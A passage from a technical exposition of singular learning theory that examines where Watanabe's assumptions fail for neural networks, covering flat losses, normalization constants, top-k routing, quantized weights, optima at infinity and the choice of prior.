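The remaining losses are smooth but contain flat terms, so Hironaka's theorem doesn't apply to them.

*Meromorphy of Local Zeta Functions in Smooth Model Cases* (Kamimoto and Nose, 2019) studies functions of the form x^a y^b times a nonvanishing smooth factor, plus a flat function, with a ≤ b. If the flat part can be absorbed into the smooth factor, the zeta function extends to the whole complex plane with poles as its only singularities, and the volume half of Watanabe's argument holds. The fluctuation half also holds if f is smooth in the parameters and its derivatives have enough finite moments. By Hadamard's lemma, a smooth function that vanishes at u = 0 is u times another smooth function, and applying the lemma repeatedly gives the division that Watanabe obtains from analyticity.

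If the flat part cannot be absorbed, the outcome depends on where it acts. Consider two variations on x²y⁴, which has λ = 1/4:

y⁴(x² + exp(−1/y²)) and x²(y⁴ + exp(−1/x²))

The loss on the left is still zero on the whole line y = 0, where most of the nearly optimal volume lies. Kamimoto and Nose prove that the zeta function of such a loss extends as far as −1/2, with a pole at −1/4. The volume law still holds, with V(ε) proportional to ε^(1/4). In the loss on the right, the flat term makes the loss positive on the line y = 0, except at the origin. The volume drops to ε^(1/4)(log 1/ε)^(−1/4), and the leading singularity of the zeta function is not a pole.

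Nose (2022), in *Meromorphic Continuation and Non-Polar Singularities of Local Zeta Functions*, shows that the zeta function can have a singularity that is not a pole even in the favourable case. For losses that include the function on the left, one occurs at −1/2. It affects only terms of V(ε) that are negligible compared with ε^(1/4), so it does not change the free energy formula. Nose adds that nobody knows whether such singularities are isolated.

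How much a harmful flat term adds to the free energy depends on its shape. The earlier example y² + exp(−1/x²) is the p = 2 case of K = y² + exp(−1/|x|^p), and Kamimoto and Nose (2018) cover every positive p. λ is always 1/2, but the zeta function behaves in three different ways as z approaches −1/2 from the right, depending on p. The table lists these behaviors, the resulting volume up to a constant, and the (1/p) log log n that the flat term adds to the free energy, with ½ log n = 6.9 for comparison.

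| p | ζ(z) near −1/2 | V(ε) | Added penalty at n = 10⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Grows like (2z+1)^(−1/2) | √ε (log 1/ε)^(−1/2) | 1.3 |
| 1 | Grows like log(1/(2z+1)) | √ε (log 1/ε)^(−1) | 2.6 |
| 1/2 | Stays finite | √ε (log 1/ε)^(−2) | 5.3 |

With the noise included, the free energy formula holds for this family with the altered log log n term, at least in the simplest model that produces the family. In that model, the data are pairs of Gaussian variables with means y and v = exp(−1/(2|x|^p)), so K is y² + v² up to a constant factor. The model is regular when y and v are its parameters, and the flatness of K in x then appears as a concentration of the prior near v = 0.

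Kamimoto, Mizuno and Nose (2026), in *Analytic Continuation of Local Zeta Functions to a Slit Complex Plane*, study where the singularities of such zeta functions can lie. They consider a function f of one variable that is zero at the origin and has a continuous nonzero derivative elsewhere, and they assume that f/f′ has a limit from each side. They state that its zeta function extends to the whole plane except for a cut along the negative real axis. Flat functions such as exp(−1/w²) meet these conditions.

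As stated, the theorem is false. The function f(w) = w²(2 + sin(log|w|)) meets every condition, since f/f′ tends to zero. But with a prior that is constant near zero, its zeta function has non-real poles at −1/2 ± i/2, which cause V(ε)/√ε to oscillate. The error in the proof is that it approximates a continuous function with a different polynomial for each order of derivative, then applies a limit that holds only for a fixed polynomial.

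The conclusion still holds for exp(−1/w²) with a prior that is constant near zero, as the substitution u = 1/w² confirms. But the cut then starts at zero, so this doesn't restore the volume law.

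## Normalization, attention, routing and low-precision weights

An analytic activation function makes a network's output analytic in its weights only if every other operation is analytic too. Most are, and top-k routing in mixture-of-experts models is the main exception in current use. Batch normalization causes a different problem, because during training each prediction depends on the other examples in the batch. Storing weights in a few bits removes the continuum of parameters that the theorems assume.

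### Attention, residual connections and pooling

Attention lets each position in a text draw on other positions. It scores pairs of positions with products of query and key vectors, then turns the scores into weights with softmax, which divides exponentials by their sum. That sum is always positive, so softmax never divides by zero, and *Next-token prediction capacity* (2024) concludes that the whole self-attention layer is analytic. Residual connections only add a layer's input to its output. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* uses these facts to prove that a transformer's final hidden state is analytic in the weights and input embeddings together, provided that the activation is analytic and the normalization includes a positive constant.

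Attention is also highly singular, because the scores depend on the query and key matrices only through their product, much as y = abx + noise depends on a and b only through ab.

For image networks, *Understanding Dynamics of Nonlinear Representation Learning and Its Application* (Kawaguchi, Zhang and Deng, 2021) lists convolution and average pooling among the analytic operations. Max pooling, which keeps the largest of several neighbouring values, is only piecewise analytic. Since max(a, b) = b + ReLU(a − b), it has a ReLU kink wherever the two largest values tie. It can also have ReLU's off region. If a filter without a bias is applied to two patches and one of them is blank, the pool returns max(0, w·x), which is ReLU(w·x). The results for piecewise functions cover max pooling in the same way as ReLU.

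### Layer and RMS normalization

Layer normalization subtracts the mean of a hidden vector's coordinates and divides by their standard deviation. RMS normalization skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square. In practice, both add a small constant δ under the square root, typically 10⁻⁵ or 10⁻⁶. This constant is usually called ε, but we already use ε for a loss threshold. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) points out that the quantity under the root is then at least δ, so both kinds of normalization are analytic everywhere.

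With δ = 0, layer normalization is undefined wherever the variance is zero. This is serious in a vector with two coordinates, because the larger coordinate always becomes 1 and the smaller −1, so the output jumps when they cross. In a vector with thousands of coordinates, the variance is zero only when all of them are equal.

A one-layer example shows what the constant does. Let w = (a, b) be a learned vector and let the output be

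w·x / √(|w|² + δ)

The two input coordinates are uncorrelated with mean 0 and variance 1, the noise has variance 1, the true parameter is (1, 0), and the prior is uniform on the disc of radius 2.

If δ = 0, the length of w cancels and the loss is K = 1 − cos θ, where θ is the angle between w and the positive a-axis. K is constant along each ray from the origin, but its value ranges from 0 to 2 across rays, so no choice of K(0) makes K continuous at the origin.

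Watanabe's theorem still applies despite this discontinuity if we use polar coordinates, where K is analytic and the Jacobian is the length r. The change of coordinates replaces the origin with a circle of directions, as resolution did for a² + b². The theorem then gives λ = 1/2, because the data constrain the angle but not the length.

If δ = 10⁻⁵, the output is also analytic at the origin. But the length of w now slightly affects the output, so different parameters give different functions, the model is regular and λ = 1. Unless w is very short, the effect on the loss is of order δ², which is undetectable until n is around 1/δ², or 10¹⁰. At a million data points, the constant matters only for vectors shorter than about 0.06, and the penalty still grows like ½ log n. The theorem is correct for this δ, but λ = 1/2 describes the penalty better at that sample size. Large language models train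 on trillions of tokens, though, so we can't assume that the constant is always negligible.

The number of redundant lengths in a real network depends on where normalization is applied. If it directly follows a linear layer, each separately normalized group of weights has one. In most current transformers, it is applied to the residual stream, the running sum of the embeddings and all earlier layers' outputs. Rescaling one matrix changes the direction of that sum. The function stays the same only if the embeddings and every layer's output weights and biases are rescaled together, so this symmetry gives the whole model just one redundant length.

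The constant δ can also determine which functions a transformer can represent. *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (Kövér, Butoi and colleagues, 2026) studies transformers with bounded weights that classify strings of bits. Attention averages over positions, so flipping one bit of a long string barely changes its output. With δ > 0, later layers can't magnify the change enough, and no such transformer recognizes a non-constant function on arbitrarily long strings. With δ = 0, the division in normalization can magnify the change without limit. Parity, which asks whether the number of ones is even, can then be represented, but only by a set of weights with zero volume. Neither result contradicts the theorems, which assume a fixed model and a fixed q, but the choice of δ can determine whether q is realizable.

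### Batch normalization

Batch normalization, common in image networks, normalizes each unit's value across the examples in a training batch. For a fixed batch and δ > 0 it is analytic in the weights, and Kawaguchi and colleagues include it in their list. But a single example no longer has its own likelihood, because its normalized value depends on the rest of the batch. In a batch of two with δ = 0, the larger value becomes 1 and the smaller −1, so a value of 3 becomes 1 when batched with a 1 and −1 when batched with a 5. Without a density p(y|x,w) for one example, the functions f(x,w) and K(w) in Watanabe's theorems don't exist.

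One workaround is to treat each batch as a single data point. If the batches are independent and the learner uses each example once, the theorems can apply, with the number of batches in place of n and λ computed from the batch loss. Training normally reshuffles the examples into new batches on every pass through the data, which violates these conditions.

After training, engineers usually replace the batch statistics with fixed running averages. Batch normalization then becomes an ordinary affine map, and every example has its own likelihood again. But freezing the statistics can change λ. Suppose the output before normalization is wx, with w uniform between −2 and 2, inputs of variance 1 and a true weight of 1. If the statistics come from a very large batch and δ = 0, the normalized output is x for every positive w, so λ = 0. If the standard deviation is frozen at 1, the output is wx and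 λ = 1/2. A local learning coefficient measured with frozen statistics therefore describes a different model from the one optimized during training.

### Top-k routing

In a mixture-of-experts layer, a router scores each subnetwork, or expert, keeps the k experts with the highest scores and combines their outputs with softmax weights. *ProbMoE* (2026) describes this selection as piecewise constant in the scores, with abrupt changes when the ranking changes. Tran Huu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) show in *Geometric and Stochastic Analysis of Discontinuities in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* that the layer is smooth while the same experts stay active, but that its output jumps where an active and an inactive expert tie. By contrast, the output stays continuous at a ReLU kink.

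The earlier finding that most current language models have analytic activations does not mean that they are analytic in all their weights. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* lists Mixtral and DeepSeek-V3 as analytic based only on their activations. Both use top-k routing, so neither is analytic in its router weights.

If the inputs have a density, averaging over them makes K continuous, though K usually still has a kink. *Soft-to-Hard Routing in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts Models* (Rastegar, 2026) proves that, under mild regularity conditions, the share of inputs within a small margin of a routing boundary is at most proportional to that margin. A small change in the router's weights therefore reassigns a proportionally small share of inputs, and K changes by a similar amount.

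Suppose x is uniform between −1 and 1, one expert outputs 0, the other outputs 1, and the router picks the second when x > t. If the true threshold is 0, the model is wrong on the inputs between 0 and t, so

K(t) = |t|/4

With t uniform between −1 and 1, V(ε) = 4ε and λ = 1, which is twice the regular value for one parameter. In an analytic model whose prior is positive at an interior optimum, λ can't exceed d/2, so routing can make learning slower than in any such model with the same number of parameters.

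The free energy formula still holds in this example, with λ = 1. But the posterior for t has a width of about 1/n, so only a few data points fall in the uncertain interval, however large n is. In the earlier example of two ReLU units that share a kink, that number grows with n. Here it doesn't, so the fluctuation never becomes Gaussian and Watanabe's derivation of λ/n fails. The link between free energy and prediction still implies that the error is 1/n to leading order, if the error has an asymptotic expansion.

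Nguyen, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical Perspective of Top-K Sparse Softmax Gating Mixture of Experts*, reach a compatible rate for maximum likelihood. They find that, with the correct number of experts, the estimated density approaches the true one at about n^(−1/2) in Hellinger distance, whose square is roughly comparable to the Kullback–Leibler divergence. But their proof relies on a lemma that small changes in the router's weights leave every routing region unchanged. The lemma is true for one-dimensional inputs, where their router can switch only at x = 0, but false in two dimensions, where turning a router vector slightly also turns the boundary.

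Text is discrete, so it has no density to average over, and Rastegar notes that his condition covers discrete data only after some smoothing. If x takes N evenly spaced values, the threshold can move within a gap without changing any output. K is then zero on an interval with prior probability 1/N, so λ = 0. The penalty grows like log n while n is well below N, then levels off near log N. Language has far more possible contexts than any dataset has tokens, so the penalty is probably still growing in practice. The volume argument for subanalytic functions covers this case because it doesn't require continuity. But a loss with jumps may have no minimizer if it approaches its infimum only from one side of a boundary.

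Several designs avoid the jump. *ReMoE* (2024) replaces top-k selection with ReLU, so an expert's weight falls to zero before the expert switches off, leaving only a kink. Adding random noise to the scores before selection also helps, because the probability of choosing each expert then varies continuously with the scores, as *Theory on Mixture-of-Experts in Continual Learning* (2024) proves. However, Tran Huu and colleagues report that ReMoE needs a new router trained from scratch, with a compute-heavy initial phase, and that two other continuous designs, Soft MoE and SMEAR, interfere with the left-to-right order that text generation requires.

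A softmax router that uses every expert is analytic at any positive temperature τ. Rastegar shows that the soft router's loss differs from the hard router's by at most a constant times τ, if outputs are bounded and the boundary is regular. In the threshold example, if the true function uses the same soft router, K is about t²/(24τ) near zero and λ returns to 1/2. With τ = 0.001, this value of λ takes effect at about a thousand data points, compared with 10¹⁰ for the normalization constant.

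### Low-precision weights

Quantization restricts each weight to a finite grid, with at most 256 values for 8 bits and 16 for 4 bits. The parameter set then has no interior, and single points have positive prior probability. Once ε is smaller than the gap between the lowest and next-lowest loss on the grid, V(ε) stops shrinking, so λ is 0. The penalty is at most minus the logarithm of the best grid point's prior probability.

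The power law still holds at scales larger than the grid spacing. The table shows roughly where the law stops holding for one weight between −1 and 1, with the optimum on the grid.

| Loss | λ before rounding | n at which growth stops, 4 bits | n at which growth stops, 8 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| w²/2 | 1/2 | 500 | 130,000 |
| w⁴ | 1/4 | 65,000 | 4 billion |

The continuous theory holds up to larger sample sizes along singular directions, because the loss is flatter there and neighbouring grid values are harder to tell apart. If the continuous optimum lies exactly midway between two grid values, both can fit equally well while giving different distributions. The free energy then gains the −μ√n term that Nagayasu and Watanabe found for ties.

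Engineers often train at higher precision and round afterwards. Learning then takes place on the finer grid, and rounding only changes the finished weights. Other methods keep continuous weights but round them each time the network runs, so the output is constant on small cells of the continuous weights. An optimal cell therefore gives λ = 0, just as the off region of a ReLU unit does.

### Ranking the failures

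The list below ranks the failures from most to least severe, according to how much of Watanabe's argument needs replacing. A more severe failure is not necessarily harder to repair. Freezing the running statistics immediately fixes the most severe one, whereas a model with top-k routing needs a different router.

| Component | What fails | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Batch normalization in training | No likelihood for a single example, so no K | A theory of whole batches, if training never reshuffles them |
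| Top-k routing | The output jumps and the noise need not become Gaussian | The free energy formula in the threshold example, with λ above d/2 |
| Weights on a coarse grid | The power law ends at the grid spacing | The continuous λ at smaller n |
| Normalization with δ = 0 | The loss is discontinuous where the variance is zero | The full theorem in the one-layer example, in polar coordinates |
| Max pooling | Kinks at ties | The results for piecewise functions |
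| Normalization with δ > 0 | No condition, but the limit may need n near 1/δ² | The full theorem |

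## Unbounded parameters and optima at infinity

Watanabe's theorems assume a compact parameter set, but nothing in a network's design limits the size of its weights. Papers on the theory usually add this limit as an assumption. Lau and colleagues restrict the parameters to a compact set with an analytic boundary, and *A note on the learning coefficient of exceptional singularities* defines the set by polynomial inequalities. Murfet and colleagues also assume compactness, although their experiments use a Gaussian prior with standard deviation 50, which allows weights of any size.

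The gap is often harmless, but it becomes serious when the low-loss region widens far from the origin, or when the loss approaches its best value only as the weights grow without limit. The tail of the prior then determines how fast the learner improves, and the free energy penalty can grow like a power of n instead of log n.

### An unbounded optimal set that does no harm

The set of optimal parameters of a ReLU network is unbounded. Since ReLU(αz) = α·ReLU(z) for every α > 0, multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by α and dividing its outgoing weights by α leaves the network's function unchanged. As α varies, the parameters trace out a curve, called an orbit. The incoming weights go to infinity as α → ∞, and the outgoing weights go to infinity as α → 0.

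Suppose the model is q·ReLU(wx), with inputs between −1 and 1, and the true function is ReLU(x). For positive w, K is proportional to (qw − 1)², so the optimal set is one branch of the hyperbola qw = 1. At a given w, the values of q with K below ε form an interval whose width is proportional to √ε/w. The low-loss region therefore gets thinner further from the origin, and its volume is √ε times a finite constant for any proper prior with a bounded, continuous, positive density. A Gaussian prior, a Cauchy prior and a uniform prior on a large box all give λ = 1/2. Widening the box from [−10, 10]² to [−100, 100]² adds about 3.9 to the free energy at every large n but doesn't change the coefficient of log n.

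Gradient flow, the continuous-time limit of gradient descent, doesn't move along these orbits either. *Topology and Geometry of the Learning Space of ReLU Networks* (Nurisso, Leroy et al., 2026) states the known conservation law for general feedforward architectures. If the loss has no regularization term, the sum of the squared incoming weights minus the sum of the squared outgoing weights stays constant for each hidden unit. Each value of this difference occurs at most once on an orbit. Training can still send the weights to infinity, but only by moving across orbits, which normally changes the function.

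### Singularities at infinity

Unlike a ReLU unit, a sigmoid unit, with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), never outputs exactly zero at finite weights, but its output tends to zero as its bias goes to −∞. Suppose the model's output is b·σ(c) plus standard Gaussian noise, with b uniform between −1 and 1, and the true output is zero. Then K = b²σ(c)²/2, and the optimal set is the line b = 0, so there are optimal parameters at finite weights. But when c is very negative, K is close to b²e^(−2|c|)/2, and the low-loss region around the line widens exponentially as c decreases.

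If c has a Gaussian prior, the prior decays faster than the region widens, and λ = 1/2, just as on a compact set. If c has a Cauchy prior, most of the nearly optimal volume comes from very negative c, where every b is good enough. The volume is then

V(ε) ≈ 2/(π log(1/ε))

so λ = 0 and the free energy penalty grows like log log n. At a million data points the penalty is about 3 with the Cauchy prior and about 6 with the Gaussian.

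Watanabe gives this kind of behaviour as his reason for requiring compactness. *Equations of States in Singular Statistical Estimation* remarks that infinity is in general a singularity even when the log density ratio is analytic at every finite parameter. It adds that if infinity is not a singularity, we can include it in the parameter space as an extra point and treat the resulting space as compact, and the theorems still hold.

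The same remark gives an example in which the model predicts x₂ as a·sin(bx₁) and the optimal set contains the line a = 0. With b large enough, the sine wave can pass arbitrarily close to almost any finite set of points. The training loss therefore keeps falling towards zero as b grows, and no maximum likelihood estimate exists. A Bayesian learner with a fixed proper prior on b is much less affected, because it averages over frequencies and gives the extreme ones little weight.

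Neural networks have a milder form of this problem. In *Likelihood ratio of unidentifiable models and multilayer neural networks* (2003), Fukumizu studied how much higher the sample's log-likelihood is under the best-fitting parameter than under the true distribution. In a regular model, this gain stays bounded in probability as the sample size n grows. Fukumizu proved that it grows at least like log n when the network has at least two redundant hidden units.

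Two steep sigmoid units with opposite signs produce a narrow bump, and with unbounded weights the bump can be narrow enough to fit the noise in one data point. There are about n places to put the bump, and the best of them raises the log-likelihood by about log n. On a compact parameter set, the bumps can't become arbitrarily narrow. Under a mild condition on the exponents, Watanabe's 2022 review gives the excess loss of maximum likelihood as 1/(2n) times the largest value of ξ_n² on the resolved optimal set, and it uses compactness to keep that largest value bounded.

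### A classifier whose best weight is infinite

In all these examples, some finite parameter is optimal. Classification with perfectly predictable labels breaks even that. Let x be uniform between −1 and 1, and let the label y be the sign of x, either 1 or −1. The model has one weight w and gives the label y probability σ(wyx). Since yx = |x|, the loss on one example is log(1 + e^(−w|x|)), and averaging over x gives

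K(w) = ∫₀¹ log(1 + e^(−wx)) dx = (1/w) ∫₀^w log(1 + e^(−u)) du

The last integral tends to π²/12, so K(w) ≈ π²/(12w) for large w. Almost all of this loss comes from inputs within about 1/w of the boundary at x = 0, where the predicted probabilities are not close to 0 or 1. K(w) decreases as w increases, but no finite w reaches the infimum of zero. Since there is therefore no optimal parameter w0, K is measured from that infimum.

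With a standard Gaussian prior, the learner has to trade fit against the prior's penalty on large weights. The marginal likelihood is roughly the integral of exp(−nK(w) − w²/2), and the exponent is largest at w = (π²n/12)^(1/3). Substituting this value gives

F_n ≈ (3/2)(π²n/12)^(2/3) ≈ 1.32 n^(2/3)

Noise doesn't alter this rate. About n^(2/3) data points lie in the uncertain interval, so their total loss varies only by order n^(1/3). The generalization error is about 0.88 n^(−1/3), or 0.0088 at a million data points, whereas λ/n with λ = 1 would give 0.000001. K ≤ ε requires w to be at least π²/(12ε), and the Gaussian prior probability of such w shrinks faster than any power of ε. λ is therefore infinite, whereas it was 0 for the flat losses.

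A Cauchy prior has density 1/(π(1 + w²)), so the probability that w exceeds a large t is about 1/(πt). This gives V(ε) ≈ 12ε/π³, so λ = 1 and m = 1, and the free energy grows like log n. The posterior now concentrates on weights of order n, where only a few data points fall in the uncertain interval. As with the threshold router, the fluctuation never becomes Gaussian, but it stays bounded, so the free energy formula still holds.

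If w is restricted to the interval [−B, B] with a uniform prior, the best weight is w = B, on the boundary. The loss is still decreasing there, so just inside the boundary the excess loss is about π²(B − w)/(12B²). Because this is linear in the distance from the optimum, λ is again 1, twice the value for a regular one-parameter model.

The table gives the free energy for each case, with K in place of its sample version.

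| Prior on w | λ | Growth of F_n | n = 1,000 | n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, standard deviation 1 | Infinite | 1.32 n^(2/3) | 130 | 13,000 |
| Gaussian, standard deviation 50 | Infinite | 0.097 n^(2/3) | 10 | 970 |
| Cauchy | 1 | log n | 8 | 15 |
| Uniform on [−100, 100] | 1 | 0.0082n + log n | 11 | 8,200 |

The last two rows have the same λ but very different free energies. With the Cauchy prior, the free energy grows as λ log n. With the cut-off, it also includes a fixed misfit of 0.0082 per data point, because the bound keeps the predicted probabilities away from 0 and 1 while the labels are deterministic. A researcher who imposes a large B to satisfy the compactness condition can validly apply the theorem, but the size of the misfit depends on B.

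The free energy's growth rate depends on the prior's tail. If the prior probability of w > t falls like t^(−α), then λ = α. If the prior density falls like exp(−w^p), the free energy grows like n^(p/(p+1)), which is n^(2/3) for a Gaussian (p = 2) and √n for a double exponential (p = 1). As p increases, the exponent approaches 1, which is its value for a prior with a hard cut-off.

Watanabe's suggestion of adding infinity to the parameter space makes this easier to see. Setting u = 1/w moves infinity to u = 0 and gives K ≈ π²u/12. A Cauchy prior on w is also a Cauchy prior on u, with positive density at zero, so nothing unusual happens. A Gaussian prior on w becomes a density proportional to exp(−1/(2u²))/u², which vanishes at zero along with all its derivatives. Watanabe warns against a prior that behaves like exp(−1/‖w‖²) near the optimum, because the errors may then fail to shrink like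 1/n. He presents this as a pathological example, but an ordinary Gaussian prior behaves this way whenever the optimum is at infinity.

The inputs matter as well as the prior. If no input lies within a distance γ of the boundary, K falls roughly like e^(−γw) instead of 1/w. Under the Gaussian prior, the penalty then grows like (log n)², and under the Cauchy prior, λ = 0. Since (log n)² is closer to the usual log n than a power of n is, separable labels cause a smaller departure from the standard result when there is a wide gap between the classes.

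### Label noise, weight decay and boundaries

Training a network with cross-entropy on separable labels also pushes its weights to grow. In the one-weight model, gradient flow on the average loss gives w ≈ (π²t/4)^(1/3) after a long time t, so the weight grows without bound. On a finite sample, the growth eventually slows to logarithmic in t, because the nearest data point lies a positive distance from the boundary.

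Label noise stops the growth. Suppose each label is wrong with probability p. Confident mistakes now cost about w|x| each, and the average loss becomes approximately

L(w) ≈ π²/(12w) + pw/2

When a fraction p of the labels is wrong, the loss has its minimum at w = π/√(6p), which is 12.8 for p = 1% and 41 for p = 0.1%. Because this minimum is finite and the loss is quadratic around it, λ returns to 1/2. Samples look the same as in the separable case until they contain a wrong label, which takes around 1/p data points.

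Weight decay also keeps the optimum finite if its strength per data point is fixed. Adding κw²/2 to the average loss moves the optimum to (π²/(12κ))^(1/3), about 20 for κ = 0.0001, and the penalized loss is quadratic there. But a fixed Gaussian prior adds w²/2 to the total loss, or only w²/(2n) per data point. This term vanishes as n grows, so the optimum moves back to infinity.

A hard limit on the weights moves the optimum to the boundary of W, but the theorems in Watanabe's 2012 paper require a minimizer in the interior. This affects the value of λ more than the method. If K rises linearly in r of the d directions at the boundary and quadratically in the others, then λ = (d + r)/2, so each weight at its limit adds 1/2 to the usual d/2. A substitution can also turn the boundary into an interior. In the one-weight classifier, writing w = B − s² turns the linear loss into a multiple of s²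 and contributes a Jacobian proportional to |s|, so the usual formula gives λ = (1 + 1)/2 = 1. *Equations of States in Singular Statistical Estimation* uses the same kind of substitution for a mixture a·p₁ + (1 − a)·p₂. The log density ratio need not be analytic at a = 0, but it becomes analytic when the two proportions are replaced by α² and β², with α² + β² = 1.

Some optima on the boundary have the same λ as they would in the interior. *Programs as Singularities* (Murfet and Troiani, 2026) studies a model that learns programs, whose parameters are probability distributions over each entry in the code of a Turing machine. The parameter set is a compact product of simplices, and ordinary, noiseless programs are at its corners. Exact solutions therefore lie on the boundary, but K is comparable there to a polynomial with no linear terms. If the polynomial's Hessian is nondegenerate, the nearly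 optimal region is a fixed fraction of an ellipsoid and λ = d/2. Murfet and Troiani argue that typical programs are much more degenerate than this.

Boxes, balls and simplices have the analytic boundary that the theorems require, but the volume law can fail when the boundary is only smooth. For example, if K = a² + b² and W is the region where 0 ≤ a ≤ 1 and 0 ≤ b ≤ exp(−1/a), the volume of the part of W where K < ε shrinks faster than any power of ε as ε → 0, so λ is infinite even though K is a polynomial and W is compact.

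### Whether a best network exists

Regression can also have its optimum at infinity, and here the analytic activations that helped with the volume law are a disadvantage. In *SAD Neural Networks*, Kranz, Gallon and colleagues (2025) study fully connected networks with activations such as tanh, softplus, SiLU and GELU. They prove that if the target is a polynomial of degree at least two, and the network and the dataset are large enough, the loss has infimum zero but no minimum.

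No exact fit exists because these networks grow at most linearly along any ray, whereas the target grows faster. Analyticity and a finiteness property of these functions then rule out a perfect match even on a large finite dataset. Arbitrarily good fits exist because differences of hidden units can imitate derivatives. With two hidden units and an output bias,

(σ(c + hx) + σ(c − hx) − 2σ(c)) / (h²σ″(c)) → x²

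as h goes to 0, for any smooth σ with σ″(c) ≠ 0. The outgoing weights grow like 1/h² while K falls like h⁴. Under a Gaussian prior, the bound from Jensen's inequality, which never used compactness, then limits the free energy penalty to order √n. A different choice of c can do better, so this is only an upper bound.

Kranz and colleagues also prove that gradient flow either converges to a critical point or diverges to infinity. For polynomial targets, any run whose loss falls below some positive threshold must diverge. In their experiments with stochastic gradient descent and Adam, which the theorem doesn't cover, the weight norm grew as the loss fell. The same happened when they used cross-entropy to train GELU networks on images of handwritten digits. Growth during a finite run is consistent with divergence but can't establish it, and the digit task is far from fitting a polynomial. Kranz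 and colleagues also note that an L2 penalty guarantees that a minimum exists and that weight decay in the optimizer prevents the divergence.

For ReLU, by contrast, *On the Existence of Optimal Shallow Feedforward Networks with ReLU Activation* (Dereich and Kassing, 2024) proves that networks with one hidden layer and one output attain their minimum loss for every continuous target, if the inputs have a continuous density on a bounded convex region. Two ReLU units can approach a jump as their kinks merge and their weights diverge, but the proof shows that some network with finite weights has a lower loss than any such discontinuous limit. The target's continuity is essential, because *Blow up phenomena for gradient descent optimization methods* (2022) proves that a minimum may not exist when a ReLU network has to fit an indicator function, which is discontinuous.

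The theorem of Dereich and Kassing also requires that, for each input, some finite output minimizes the loss. Cross-entropy with perfectly predictable labels doesn't meet this requirement, because a more extreme output always gives a lower loss. Cross-entropy does meet it if the probability of each label varies continuously with the input and stays strictly between 0 and 1. Label noise can therefore keep a classifier's optimal weights finite, whereas using ReLU alone doesn't guarantee this.

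So a shallow ReLU regression can have an optimum but violate analyticity, while a GELU network can satisfy analyticity but have no optimum. Replacing ReLU with a smooth activation to meet Watanabe's conditions may therefore fix the first violation but introduce the second.

Networks also approach such limits in ordinary training. In *Flat Channels to Infinity in Neural Loss Landscapes*, Martinelli, van Meegen and colleagues (2025) trained small networks on regression tasks from standard random starting points. Many runs ended in long channels along which the loss falls extremely slowly. In a channel, the incoming weights of two or more units become equal while their outgoing weights diverge with opposite signs. A pair's combined output then tends to cσ(w·x) + (v·x)σ′(w·x), the same kind of limit as for the earlier pair of tanh units. Channels appeared in both shallow and deep networks, and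 more often for rougher targets. Their final losses were similar to those of finite minima.

A pair of tanh units illustrates how a channel affects the free energy. Let the true function be x·tanh′(x), and let the model's two units have incoming weights near 1 ± h and outgoing weights near ±1/(2h). The pair approximates the true function with an error of order h², so K is of order h⁴. With a Gaussian prior, balancing nh⁴ against the prior's penalty of order 1/h² gives a free energy that grows like n^(1/3). With independent Cauchy priors, counting volumes gives λ = 5/2, above the value of 2 for a regular model with four parameters, so the exponent again depends on the prior's tail.

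Martinelli and colleagues point out that, without careful inspection, a channel looks like a flat minimum at finite weights. This is a practical difficulty for the local learning coefficient, because it is defined at a local minimum and a point partway along a channel isn't one, even if the loss barely changes late in training. Inspecting the outgoing weights of nearly identical units would help detect a channel.

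No one knows how often large networks have optima at infinity. *Mathematical Introduction to Deep Learning* (2023) describes whether parameters stay bounded during training as an open problem in most settings, and notes that many convergence theorems simply assume they do. Proofs that a minimum exists for shallow networks don't settle the question for transformers, which have many layers, several outputs and normalization. Weight decay keeps transformer weights finite in practice, but the optimum then depends on the strength of the decay.

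## Priors, weight decay and initialization

Watanabe's theorems place only weak conditions on the prior, and the usual choices satisfy them. Identifying the prior of a trained network is harder. Weight decay and random initialization both resemble priors, but treating either as a prior requires further assumptions.

### What the theorems ask

The prior density must be a nonnegative analytic function times a positive smooth one. If it is positive on the optimal set, λ depends only on K. Gaussian and uniform priors on a compact set qualify, as *A note on the learning coefficient of exceptional singularities* confirms. The result for λ does not require a smooth prior. By a comparison rule in Watanabe's 2022 review, raising the prior density never raises λ, and multiplying it by a positive constant leaves λ unchanged. The double exponential prior has a kink at zero, but on a compact set it is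 within constant factors of a Gaussian, so both give the same λ.

A prior that vanishes at the optimum does change λ. For K = w² and a density proportional to |w|^a near zero, with a > −1, the prior mass where K ≤ ε is proportional to ε^((a+1)/2), so

λ = (a + 1)/2

At n = 10,000, the penalty λ log n is 13.8 when a = 2, instead of the usual 4.6. A negative a makes the density infinite at zero and lowers λ, for example to 1/4 when a = −1/2.

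Where the prior is zero also matters. In the model y = abx + noise with a true slope of zero, a prior proportional to the squared distance from the origin lowers m from 2 to 1 but leaves λ at 1/2. λ doesn't change because the prior is still positive on the rest of both axes.

A prior that is flat over weights can be far from flat over functions. If a and b are uniform between −1 and 1, the slope c = ab has density ½ log(1/|c|), which is infinite at zero. This concentration of prior mass near zero makes the singular penalty smaller than the regular one.

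### Jeffreys' prior

Jeffreys' prior has a density proportional to the square root of the determinant of the Fisher information matrix. Statisticians like it because it doesn't depend on the choice of coordinates. It assigns mass to a region of parameters according to how many distinguishable distributions the region contains, so a large region of nearly identical networks gets little mass.

Jeffreys' prior removes the advantage of singular models. In *Algebraic Information Geometry for Learning Machines with Singularities*, Watanabe proved that this prior gives λ of at least d/2 when q is realizable, whereas a positive prior gives at most d/2. For networks with one hidden layer and an activation such as tanh, he found that Jeffreys' prior gives λ of exactly d/2, with m = 1.

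In a one-unit example, the output is a·tanh(bx), the inputs are uniform between −1 and 1, and the true function is zero. Near the origin, K behaves like a²b² and the Fisher determinant behaves like a²b⁶, so Jeffreys' prior is proportional to |a||b|³. The exponents for the two coordinates are (1 + 1)/2 = 1 and (3 + 1)/2 = 2. The smaller is λ = 1, which equals d/2, whereas a uniform prior gives λ = 1/2. Jeffreys' prior therefore gives the BIC penalty to leading order.

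In that paper, Watanabe recommended Jeffreys' prior for choosing between models, but not for prediction. In his 2024 review, he writes that this prior makes the generalization error far larger than other priors do.

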